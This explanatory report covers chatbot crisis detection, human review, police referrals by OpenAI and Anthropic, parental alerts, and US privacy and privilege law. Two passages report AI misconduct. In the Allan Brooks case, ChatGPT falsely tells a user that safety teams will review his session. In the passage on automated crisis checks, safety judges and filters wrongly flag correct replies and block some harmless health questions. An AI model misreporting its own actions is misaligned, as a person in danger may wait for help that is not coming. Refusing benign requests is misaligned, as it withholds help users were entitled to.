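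The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues also casts doubt on how much these messages help. Of the participants, 89.1% said that an AI had suggested professional or crisis support, and nearly all of them approved. But those who received such suggestions more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional afterwards. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted, though people with supportive friends may have received that suggestion more often. Participants' favourite reply to a statement of suicidal thoughts acknowledged the person before showing crisis resources.

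Automated systems can also require unnecessary crisis messages. In the tests by Lyu's team, a language model used as a safety judge wrongly flagged 55 of 65 replies as missing a crisis resource when they already contained one. The team's own rule-based system didn't make that mistake, but it had a higher rate of false crisis alarms (48.1% compared with 28.4%). It treated every uncertain case as the most serious possibility. After one revision, it blocked 16% of replies to a set of mostly harmless health questions, up from 6%. The two trainees saw these drawbacks and chose to keep the cautious setting.

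Better detection helps only if the response is good. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading language models on simulated crises. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step that clinicians had specified, such as naming the right crisis service, though most of those replies offered some other route to help. A lower detection threshold would not have added the missing steps, because the models had already recognised the crisis.

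The best threshold for a crisis message depends heavily on how much harm an unnecessary one does. With the invented figures used earlier, a gentler reply is worthwhile above a probability of 0.5%. If the reply includes a crisis message that does ten times as much harm when unnecessary, the threshold rises to 4.8%. A company could estimate that harm by comparing users who scored just above the threshold, and so saw the message, with users who scored just below it and didn't. The two groups should be almost equally at risk, so a difference in how they felt the next day, or in whether they contacted anyone, would probably be due to the message.

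## How companies review and refer flagged conversations

What a company does after its classifier flags a conversation depends mainly on whom the user seems likely to hurt. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes how the company handles possible violence against other people:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, language models that reason about a conversation, lists of blocked terms and a technique that recognises copies of known files.
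2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation together with the messages around it and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on.
3. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and rate the overall risk using structured criteria.
4. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

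Only a small share of cases reaches the third step. Banning a user and referring one are separate decisions, because someone can break OpenAI's rules on violence without posing an imminent danger to anyone. When OpenAI bans someone for violence, it usually closes the account and tells nobody else. Users can appeal a ban.

The fourth step leaves much to judgement. OpenAI may refer a user who has not explicitly discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Peterson's study of mass shooters suggests why. Of the 79 who revealed their intentions beforehand, 44 had only threatened violence in general, so a rule requiring all three details would have excluded more than half of them. But without those details, reviewers have less evidence, and two of them may reach different verdicts on the same conversation. OpenAI consults mental health and behavioural experts about difficult cases, but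 it doesn't report how often its reviewers agree.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically, without a reviewer, when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Ending a chat stops the chatbot from helping with a plan, but it also stops the user from sending messages that might have shown whether the danger was real.

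### The route for self-harm

OpenAI treats suicidal users differently. ChatGPT gives them local crisis resources, encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust, and directs them to emergency help in the most serious cases. In 2025, the company said it directed these users to professional resources instead of contacting the police, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

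This approach protects users from an unwanted police visit, and the chatbot can respond at once to everyone it recognises as suicidal. But it also means an adult can describe a suicide plan in detail without any other person learning of it. Futurism describes a lawsuit over the death of a woman named Alice, who told ChatGPT a month before she died that she was thinking about ways to kill herself. The chatbot sometimes suggested helplines. The lawsuit alleges that her conversations never reached a human reviewer, despite clear warning signs.

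OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. These parents can't read the conversations, and OpenAI shares only what they need to keep the teenager safe. Since July 2026, they also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. In April, the company announced that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support. This might suit someone like Ellen, who hides her thoughts from her doctor for fear of what her mother might learn, but it wouldn't help people who have nobody to name.

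Some people are a danger to both themselves and others. Peterson and colleagues found that shooters who had been suicidal were more likely to reveal their plans, so a company that handles suicide and violence separately has to notice when a conversation moves from one to the other.

Users can also be wrong about whether anyone has seen their messages. Fortune (2025) reports that Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spiralled into paranoia for about three weeks while using ChatGPT. When he demanded that the chatbot report itself to OpenAI, it told him that the company's safety teams would review the session, according to Futurism. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full conversations, explained that ChatGPT can't request a human review or detect whether an automatic flag exists. Someone in danger who believes such a promise may wait for help that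 isn't coming.

### Rules at other services

Anthropic also combines automated classifiers with human review. According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), the company's policy is to give authorities information about users only when valid legal process requires it. The company makes an exception if it believes that there is an emergency involving imminent physical harm or death and that sharing information without delay may help prevent the harm.

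Anthropic's exception, unlike OpenAI's standard for referrals, isn't limited to harm to others. Its wording would also cover a user who was about to attempt suicide, though it doesn't show how often Anthropic makes such disclosures. OpenAI has published more about the steps that lead to a referral, while Anthropic's exception mainly describes when the company may share information.

A service built for mental health care can send alerts to clinicians, as Sona does. Clinicians are trained to assess suicide risk and can decide whether a user needs urgent help. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot usually has no clinician responsible for its users, so if it wants someone outside the company to act, it has to contact a relative or the emergency services.

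### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out how much the company left out:

- which countries and agencies received the referrals
- how many concerned threats to specific people
- how many led to arrests or charges
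- how many referrals it had made in earlier quarters
- how many users or conversations it had drawn them from

The last of these can be estimated roughly. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users in September 2026. That makes about one referral in three months for every five million weekly users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 7,500 of those five million in a single week. The referral figure counts decisions to call the police, while the 0.15% estimate is based on what people wrote, so the gap doesn't show that suicidal users are thousands of times more common than violent ones.

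OpenAI also seems to contact the authorities about possible emergencies far more often than they contact OpenAI. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, or about five a month. OpenAI made about 67 referrals a month in the third quarter. This comparison assumes that the number of requests stayed similar. OpenAI publishes an exact count of its reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation, which was 126,597 in the first half of the year, so it could presumably publish an exact count of police referrals too.

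OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with a new edition every six months. Rijo reports that it will contain anonymised examples and "relevant data", but that the company has not committed to any particular measure. The total number of referrals alone would be hard to interpret, because it could rise if there were more users, if users were more candid or more violent, or if reviewers had started referring weaker cases. Counts of flags, reviews, investigations and referrals would help distinguish these explanations. If flags doubled while reviewers referred the same share of them, a change in what users wrote would be more likely than a change in reviewers' standards, provided the classifier and its threshold had stayed the same.

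### Four cases

In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI detected the conversations, reviewed them and reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators. The police arrested him, he pleaded guilty, and a court ordered eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring. Drawing on American reports, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) writes in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that the man had also told ChatGPT he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. If the lawyer is right, the man falsely presented himself as armed, and reviewers would have struggled to discover this from the conversation alone.

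According to news reports that Rijo summarises, Brazilian authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was free again on 13 August, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal because they might show that he was using the chatbot to invent a story or that it had encouraged him. OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to read the whole exchange, but if the lawyer is right, the Brazilian authorities couldn't.

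OpenAI linked to a report of this arrest to support its statement that the third-quarter referrals were disrupting violent plots. But if the man spent the 54 days before 13 August in custody, the police arrested him around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began. His case therefore isn't evidence about the 200 referrals, though he may well have been dangerous.

In the third case, which concerns Anthropic, a 30-year-old woman in Florida allegedly told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she intended to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and early the next morning wrote of a "last chance" and of getting a new gun. According to Tech Times UK's summary of the arrest report, Anthropic's systems flagged what she had typed, and human reviewers then reported her to law enforcement. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and the authorities charged her with making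 a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed how it handled the conversation.

The sheriff said the woman used AI like a "diary". In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Wilkins (2026) infers that she didn't know Anthropic's employees could read her messages. If so, her case fits the illusion of privacy that Weisband and Kiesler described.

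OpenAI made the opposite decision about the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The user described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, and an automated system flagged the conversations. About a dozen employees discussed them, and some saw them as a warning sign, according to The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Christian reports in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* that employees urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but they declined. OpenAI banned the account. The shooting took place about eight months later, on 10 February 2026.

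OpenAI explained afterwards that it referred a user only if the messages indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as The Post Millennial reports. According to the provincial government, the company did not mention the conversations when it met officials the day after the shooting, and it waited another day before asking for help to contact the national police. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the failure to report the user "very disturbing" and summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa, according to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?*

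The requirement that harm be imminent is hard to apply to someone who discloses early. In June 2025 the attacker may not have decided on anything, and a reviewer could reasonably have concluded that no attack was about to happen. Waiting for clearer signs makes sense only if the company can still see them, and a ban makes that less likely. A banned user who opens another account or moves to another chatbot may disclose more in conversations that aren't linked to the earlier ones. OpenAI says it looks for other accounts belonging to people it bans, but it can't follow them to another company's service.

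Employees had to judge the Tumbler Ridge conversations without knowing that an attack would follow, and alongside conversations from people who would never hurt anyone, so the warning was less obvious than it seems in hindsight. But several people had read the messages and thought the police should know, which is stronger evidence than an automated flag.

In the three cases that led to a referral, the users had reportedly said they intended to hurt particular people. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had described scenarios, as someone writing fiction might also do. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but reviewers will find it easiest to refer people who state their intentions plainly, and those people are not necessarily the most dangerous.

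### How much reviewers can read

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that "cannot keep up" with the disturbing messages people send to ChatGPT. Sarah, a former team member, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

A small team would struggle to review all the flagged conversations. If 0.15% of a billion weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is 1.5 million people a week. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each could get through 480 in a 40-hour week, so OpenAI would need about 3,100 full-time reviewers for these users alone. This helps explain why it relies on the chatbot for most of its response to suicidal adults.

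Five minutes is also too short for many conversations. OpenAI asks its reviewers to consider the context and any pattern over time, which should make their decisions better but also slower. Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT totaled about a million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them all would take about 67 hours.

When a review team is already close to its limit, a modest increase in users' candour can make its backlog grow much faster. Suppose that 1,000 conversations a day need review and the team can read 900. The backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 3,000 after a month. If users become more candid and the number needing review rises by 20%, to 1,200, the backlog grows by 300 a day, three times as fast. Reviewers can read the most alarming conversations first, but then the classifier's ranking determines who waits, and people who only hint at danger may wait longest.

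### Tests of parental alerts

In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American organisation Common Sense Media, published tests of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers. It ran the same prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, more than 4,000 in all. The Institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, but says it alone controls its research.

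Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and none of these conversations led to an alert. Testers received alerts only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The Institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a teenager's statement is.

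Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. If OpenAI sent an alert for half of such accounts, the chance of 13 in a row without one would be about 1 in 8,000. If it sent one for only a quarter, the chance would still be about 1 in 42. These calculations assume the accounts were independent, but the same testers may have used similar wording on all of them. The older accounts may also have differed from the new ones in ways besides age, such as how many alarming messages they contained.

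It is reasonable to take a user's history into account. OpenAI notes that a message can seem harmless by itself but worrying as part of a longer pattern. Suppose 100 of 10,000 teenagers are suicidal, and each week the system flags 60% of them and 2% of the others. Alerting parents after a single flag would produce 60 correct alerts and 198 false ones in the first week. Waiting for flags in two consecutive weeks would produce 36 correct alerts and about four false ones. The real improvement would be smaller, because a teenager who is flagged for writing dark song lyrics one week will probably write more the next and be flagged again.

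However, a company that waits can miss someone who discloses only once. In this example, 24 of the 60 suicidal teenagers flagged in the first week set off no alert by the end of the second, and the other 36 have to wait a week. A teenager might also use a new account to disclose something they have never told anyone. The usual reason for waiting is that a single message may be ambiguous, which hardly applied to the testers' explicit statements.

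Alerts can't reach the parents of a teenager whom the system treats as an adult. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says OpenAI will automatically place users in the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. The Institute's testers registered some accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of those accounts switched to the teen version, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

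The Institute also found that, after the launch, ChatGPT failed to direct teenage users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that warranted it, across the mental health conditions tested. A teenager on a new account could therefore get no crisis message and have no alert sent to a parent.

### Why cases cannot give error rates

The test of parental alerts could reveal missed cases because the testers knew what they had typed. A company can't check real referrals this way, because to calculate how often they are right, it would have to know what each user would have done if nobody had intervened.

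| | User would have attacked | User would not have attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Company refers the user | Police intervene and no attack follows | Police intervene and no attack follows |
| Company does not refer the user | An attack follows | No attack follows and nobody examines the decision |

When police intervene successfully, the public cannot tell a prevented attack from a false alarm. Suppose a company refers 200 people and no attacks follow. If 100 of them would have attacked someone, the company prevented 100 attacks and half its referrals were false alarms. If only two would have, 99% were false alarms.

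The Florida man's guilty plea is good evidence that he made the threats, but it doesn't show that he would have carried them out. Police sometimes find evidence of how likely an attack was, such as a weapon or a trip to the victim's home. This helps in assessing a single case, but calculating an error rate would require the same information about every referral.

When a company doesn't refer a user, the public learns of that decision only if the user later attacks someone. If a user describes a shooting, loses their account and hurts no one, the case isn't reported. The Tumbler Ridge case therefore shows that OpenAI missed at least one attacker, but not whether it misses one in three or one in 300. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many people it referred who would otherwise have carried out an attack, which can't be observed when intervention succeeds.

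The referrals that reach the news are also not a representative sample. An arrest creates a public record, and prosecutors and sheriffs often have reason to publicise it. If officers visit someone, find a misunderstanding and leave, that person has good reason to keep quiet about it. The three referrals described above all ended in an arrest, but this doesn't mean that most of OpenAI's 200 referrals did.

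A company could still estimate part of what is missing by checking with the authorities, under strict privacy rules, how many of the users it banned for violent conversations but didn't refer were later arrested for violence. If 10 of 5,000 were, the rate would be 0.2%. That would probably underestimate the share who committed violence, because some attackers are never caught and some users can't be identified. If the arrest rate among other users of similar age and sex were 0.1%, the banned users would be about twice as likely to be arrested for violence, but 99.8% of them would have no such arrest.

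Researchers could learn about false alarms by studying users whom reviewers almost referred. If reviewers apply the referral standard consistently, users just below it should be similar to those just above it. So if 2% of those just below it went on to commit violence, roughly 2% of those just above it would probably have done so without a referral. This estimate would not apply to people who make the most explicit threats, because no responsible company would leave a comparable group unreported.

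## What confidentiality users expect and what they get

A company's staff can read a flagged conversation and pass it to the police, but many users know little about this. Interviews and surveys suggest that most are unsure who can see their chats, while a sizeable minority assume they have legal protections that don't exist.

### What users believe

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. They kept the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. They asked participants where they thought their data went, how long companies kept it and what they knew about legal protections.

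Seven of the 21 participants believed that health privacy rules such as HIPAA, the American Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, covered what they typed. One assumed she had accepted something like a therapist's confidentiality agreement when she clicked to agree to ChatGPT's terms. Seventeen had only vague ideas about how companies stored or used their data, and 13 never read privacy policies. The sample is too small to show how common the mistake about HIPAA is. Even if the participants had been a random sample of such users, the 95% confidence interval would run from 15% to 57%.

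Ten participants disguised or withheld details to protect themselves. One asked the chatbot to tell a story about "a 65-year-old woman in a book" and then discussed her own troubles as if they were the character's. A classifier that discounts fiction might miss a true account like hers. The other 11 participants took no precautions. Five of them thought precautions were pointless, and seven acknowledged possible harm but cared more about immediate relief.

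Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) told chatbots things they would not tell another person, partly because the conversation felt private. Those who knew more about how companies use data were not reliably more worried or more cautious.

National surveys cover many more people but mostly measure comfort and concern. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 51% of American adults use chatbots. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) used the same survey in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* to report how willing people are to share health information. The research organisation KFF asked about medical privacy, and AARP, which represents older Americans, asked who would have access to the information. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* tested knowledge of specific facts. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed only ChatGPT users in *Understanding Privacy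 Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 3,488 US adults, June 2026; answers from the 34% who use chatbots for health | How comfortable would you be sharing personal health information with a chatbot? | 29% extremely or very, 42% somewhat, 26% not too or not at all |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February to March 2026 | Are you concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools? | 77% concerned, including 65% of those who had shared such information |
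| AARP | 1,031 US adults aged 50 or over, February 2026 | Who will have access to health information you enter into a generative AI tool? | 57% unsure; 6% thought only they would |
| DuckDuckGo | 1,944 US adults, June 2026 | Which of six facts about chat privacy did you know? | 25% knew that courts or police can subpoena chats; 43% knew none of the six |
| Tran and colleagues | 300 US ChatGPT users | How sensitive are chatbot conversations, and will yours stay private? | 82% sensitive or highly sensitive; on average, they doubted their chats would stay private |

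The questions in the table are paraphrased. In AARP's survey, people who were unsure outnumbered those who expected complete secrecy by more than nine to one. But 34% believed that regulations would keep their information confidential if an AI tool called itself "HIPAA compliant". AARP calls this a mistake, because most AI tools don't have to meet the standards that apply to health care platforms.

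Tran's team asked users whether their conversations would stay private, using a scale on which 50 was neutral. The average answer was about 0.4 standard deviations below neutral. If the answers followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of users doubted that their chats would stay private. This is compatible with the interviews, since someone can fear hackers and still assume that the law binds the company.

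A DuckDuckGo survey found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. This doesn't show that a third of users tell chatbots things nobody else knows, because a person who told a chatbot and her husband about a diagnosis but hid it from a colleague would count. DuckDuckGo did not weight the results. It also sells a private chatbot service and so benefits when people worry about other chatbots.

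Tran's team also asked each participant to rate 30 invented situations in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations. Participants found this more acceptable if they had consented, if the conversations were anonymous or if identifying details had been removed. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital, a technology company or a government agency. A police referral identifies the user and usually happens without specific consent, so participants would probably find it less acceptable. However, none of the situations gave protecting someone in immediate danger as the purpose, and doing so might have changed their answers.

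### What the law protects

American therapists must generally keep what clients tell them confidential, with exceptions for serious danger. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, explain that these exceptions generally let a therapist tell people who can prevent the harm, and only as much as they need to know. The 1976 *Tarasoff* case in California went further by requiring therapists to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim when a patient presents a serious danger of violence to somebody else.

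HIPAA applies to particular organisations, mainly health care providers and businesses that handle data for them. It usually doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot, even when the conversation is medical. If Ellen lives in the United States, HIPAA would normally protect the clinic form on which she ticked "several days", but not the much fuller account she typed to a chatbot that night.

Another American law, the Stored Communications Act, restricts what email and messaging providers can disclose. Law enforcement generally needs a warrant to read the contents of messages, but a provider may disclose them voluntarily in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. Cheon's team leaves open whether the Act applies directly to chatbot companies.

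| Rule | Who must follow it | Danger that allows disclosure | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tarasoff* and California's related rules | Psychotherapists | Serious threat of violence to an identifiable or foreseeable victim | Yes, to use reasonable care to protect the victim |
| HIPAA | Health care providers and certain businesses that work for them | Serious and imminent threat | No |
| Stored Communications Act | Email and messaging providers, perhaps chatbot companies | Emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury | No |

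OpenAI (2026) sets a similar standard in its policy on government requests. The company requires a warrant or its equivalent before giving American police the contents of a conversation, unless it believes in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. That exception refers to danger to "a person", which could include the user. OpenAI therefore seems to send suicidal adults to crisis services instead of the police by choice, not because this standard requires it.

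OpenAI also promises to tell users before it answers a government demand for their data, except when the law forbids it or in exceptional cases such as emergencies. No such promise covers referrals a company makes on its own initiative. Cheon and colleagues had three evaluators read 27 public documents from six large American AI companies, and found that none of the companies disclosed whether it would tell a user after a referral. None explained which specific facts would trigger a referral, or whether its broad terms on sharing data overrode its narrower safety notices. A user who has read only the safety notice may underestimate what the company can share.

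Privacy policies also allow other uses of conversations. All six developers examined in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) used chats to train their systems. A therapist's client might not expect their sessions to be used in a similar way.

European users have stronger rights over their data. Robbins notes in *Against an AI Privilege* that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people see and delete their data and limits the purposes for which companies may use it. But the regulation doesn't create a privilege that would keep conversations with AI out of court. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, which requires a judicially authorised order before giving data to Irish authorities. The Irish company makes the same exception for emergencies as the American one.

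### The order to keep deleted chats

Deleting a conversation doesn't always remove the company's copy. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. But in May 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, a court ordered the company to keep its chat logs so that the New York Times could look for evidence of copyright violations. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* explains the court's reasoning that even short-lived data can become important evidence once a lawsuit begins.

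The order applied to ordinary ChatGPT accounts, free and paid, and to many developers who used OpenAI's models, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Someone with an ordinary account who described a suicide plan in June 2025 and deleted the chat the next morning therefore could not rely on OpenAI to erase it within the usual 30 days.

OpenAI's general duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) made two main exceptions. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to websites the news organisations had named. OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*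 (2025) that only a small legal and security team can open the stored data and that it was not giving the data to the newspaper at that time.

On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders for OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a different set of conversations, consisting of 20 million chat logs. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the courts rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for the relevant conversations and hand over only those. Stein also rejected the argument that producing the logs would invade users' privacy.

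According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the logs were a de-identified sample from the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps. The sample was therefore at most about one log in 1,000. Removing names and addresses reduces the risk to users, but someone who knows the writer might still recognise a detailed account of a divorce or a suicide attempt.

### United States v. Heppner

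In February 2026, a federal judge in New York considered whether privilege protects what a defendant types to a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to work out a possible defence. His lawyers had not told him to. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, gave three reasons why it did not apply:

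1. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim.
2. The exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect them, use them for training and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
3. Heppner had not used Claude for the purpose of obtaining legal advice. Because he had acted on his own, what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, not whether he later shared its answers with his lawyers, and Claude disclaims giving such advice. Rakoff thought this point was closer, and suggested that the answer might have been different if the lawyers had directed him to use Claude.

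Rakoff also held that the work-product doctrine, which protects preparations for a lawsuit, did not apply because Heppner had acted on his own. Even legal advice from Heppner's lawyers lost its privilege when he typed it into Claude, as it would have if he had told any other outsider.

Roth and Wexler argue in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that the ruling misreads existing law. Courts already protect some conversations with interpreters, accountants and other non-lawyers if they are necessary for legal services, even when the client chose the helper. Roth and Wexler add that federal rules protect preparations made by the parties as well as by their lawyers. Lawfare objects to the weight Rakoff gave the privacy policy, since lawyers who take reasonable precautions can store privileged documents with a cloud company without losing privilege.

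Other courts have protected AI-assisted work by people who represented themselves. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* gives two examples, *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*. These litigants had no lawyer to direct them, so the decisions do not directly contradict Rakoff's.

Heppner's case did not involve mental health, but Rakoff's first two reasons would apply to someone who claimed the privilege that covers psychotherapy. A chatbot is not a licensed therapist, and the same privacy policy covers a conversation about suicide. Roth and Wexler's argument would not help much either, because it covers people who use a chatbot to communicate with a lawyer, while someone like Ellen uses one instead of talking to a professional.

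### How often governments ask for data

The agents in Heppner's case found the chats among his belongings, but governments also ask companies for chats. The table shows the number of requests to OpenAI and, in brackets, how many led it to disclose data. The OpenAI headline counts for 2026 cover only requests received. "Content" means what users typed or uploaded and what the system replied, while "non-content" means details such as names and payment information.

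| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July to December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Content requests to OpenAI rose nearly sixfold between late 2024 and late 2025, a period for which it published comparable reports, and then almost doubled in the next six months. They remain rare for a service of this size. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed the contents of 84 accounts, about one for every ten million weekly users. In the same period, Anthropic received two content requests, 20 non-content requests and no emergency requests.

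OpenAI referred users to police more often than governments asked it for users' conversations. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, while government requests for content averaged 73 per quarter in the first half of the year, though one request can cover several accounts.

These totals leave out private lawsuits, which can expose far more conversations. The order in the copyright case covered 20 million logs. For an ordinary civil subpoena, OpenAI (2026) says it will notify the user before disclosing data "where legally possible and appropriate". The totals also leave out national security requests, which OpenAI reports only as a range, between 0 and 249 in late 2025.

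### A privilege for conversations with AI

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman (2025) called for conversations with AI to have the same protection as those with doctors and lawyers. He argued that people increasingly bring the same sensitive questions to chatbots. He accepted exceptions for the gravest risks, including threats to someone's life and plans to harm others, which might go to human reviewers.

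The best argument for a privilege is that courts may lose little evidence by recognising it, because if people would say nothing without it, there would be no conversation to read. The US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy partly because clinicians agreed that confidentiality was essential to treatment. Someone who can't afford a therapist arguably needs the same freedom to speak.

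Robbins replies that privileges protect relationships with people who have enforceable duties. A therapist can lose a licence for revealing a secret, but a chatbot has no licence and the company can change its terms. Robbins also sees no evidence that a privilege is necessary, because people already tell chatbots sensitive things without one. But some users confide because they wrongly believe that the law protects them, so their current behaviour doesn't show what they would disclose if they knew the rules.

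A privilege would also leave the company free to read the conversations. The International Center for Law & Economics questions why courts should be unable to see a chat that the provider can use for training or advertising. Robbins adds that a privilege could shield companies from scrutiny. OpenAI has an interest in such a privilege, since a broad one might have helped it resist the demand for 20 million logs.

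Swire, a privacy law scholar quoted in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, would consider a narrower version that applied only when a service clearly announced that its chatbot was acting as a doctor or lawyer. That boundary would be easier to understand, but it would exclude most conversations in which people mention suicide to a general-purpose chatbot.

### A duty to warn

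Unlike a privilege, which would limit what courts can learn, a duty to warn would require companies to alert someone. Cheon's team describes a proposal by Lior (2026) for a narrow duty to protect or warn, modelled on *Tarasoff* and applied case by case. Companies already decide which users to report, and in the Tumbler Ridge case OpenAI's leaders decided not to report the user. Supporters can argue that a public legal standard would be fairer than a private one, and that a potential victim's safety should not depend on which chatbot the attacker used.

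The main objection is that a company afraid of being sued would report too many people. In the earlier threshold example, a false alarm counted as a loss of 3,000 units and a missed case as a loss of 2,000, so a police referral was worthwhile only above a 60% probability of harm. If a company also expected to lose 10,000 units in court for each missed case, its own threshold would fall to 3,000 / (3,000 + 12,000), or 20%. It would then report some people who were four times as likely to be harmless as dangerous.

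This concern has a precedent in the reporting of child sexual abuse material. American platforms must report such material once they know about it, and research cited by Cheon's team found that the number and poor quality of reports had strained law enforcement. A statement that might be a threat is usually harder to judge than an image. A therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding, whereas a reviewer may have only the log.

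### A duty only to refer users to help

Lawmakers could instead require companies to direct users to help without telling anyone else. Mistakenly referring someone to help would usually do less harm than sending police needlessly, so a service could apply this duty to many more people. It would also spare people the unnecessary hospitalisations and confrontations with police that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can cause, according to work cited by Cheon's team.

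But a legal duty to show a crisis message would not protect the former girlfriend of a man who ignores the message and keeps planning to kill her. It may not do enough for suicidal users either, since Varadarajan and colleagues found no link between frequent suggestions of professional help and contacting a professional. Companies could easily obey the law without helping anyone, unless it also required them to measure what users did next.

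### Keeping and reading less

A company cannot hand over a conversation that it never kept and cannot read. The International Center for Law & Economics describes two ways to keep conversations out of a company's reach. A model can run on the user's own device or in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that the company operating it can't look inside. Either would protect users from hackers, curious employees and lawyers in unrelated lawsuits, and neither requires courts to create a new legal privilege.

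Human review requires someone to read the conversation. A sealed system could still detect a suicide plan and change the chatbot's reply, but staff could not check whether a threat was fiction. Keeping less data would also make it harder to notice danger that builds over weeks. Minimal retention would not have helped Heppner, because agents found the documents in his possession.

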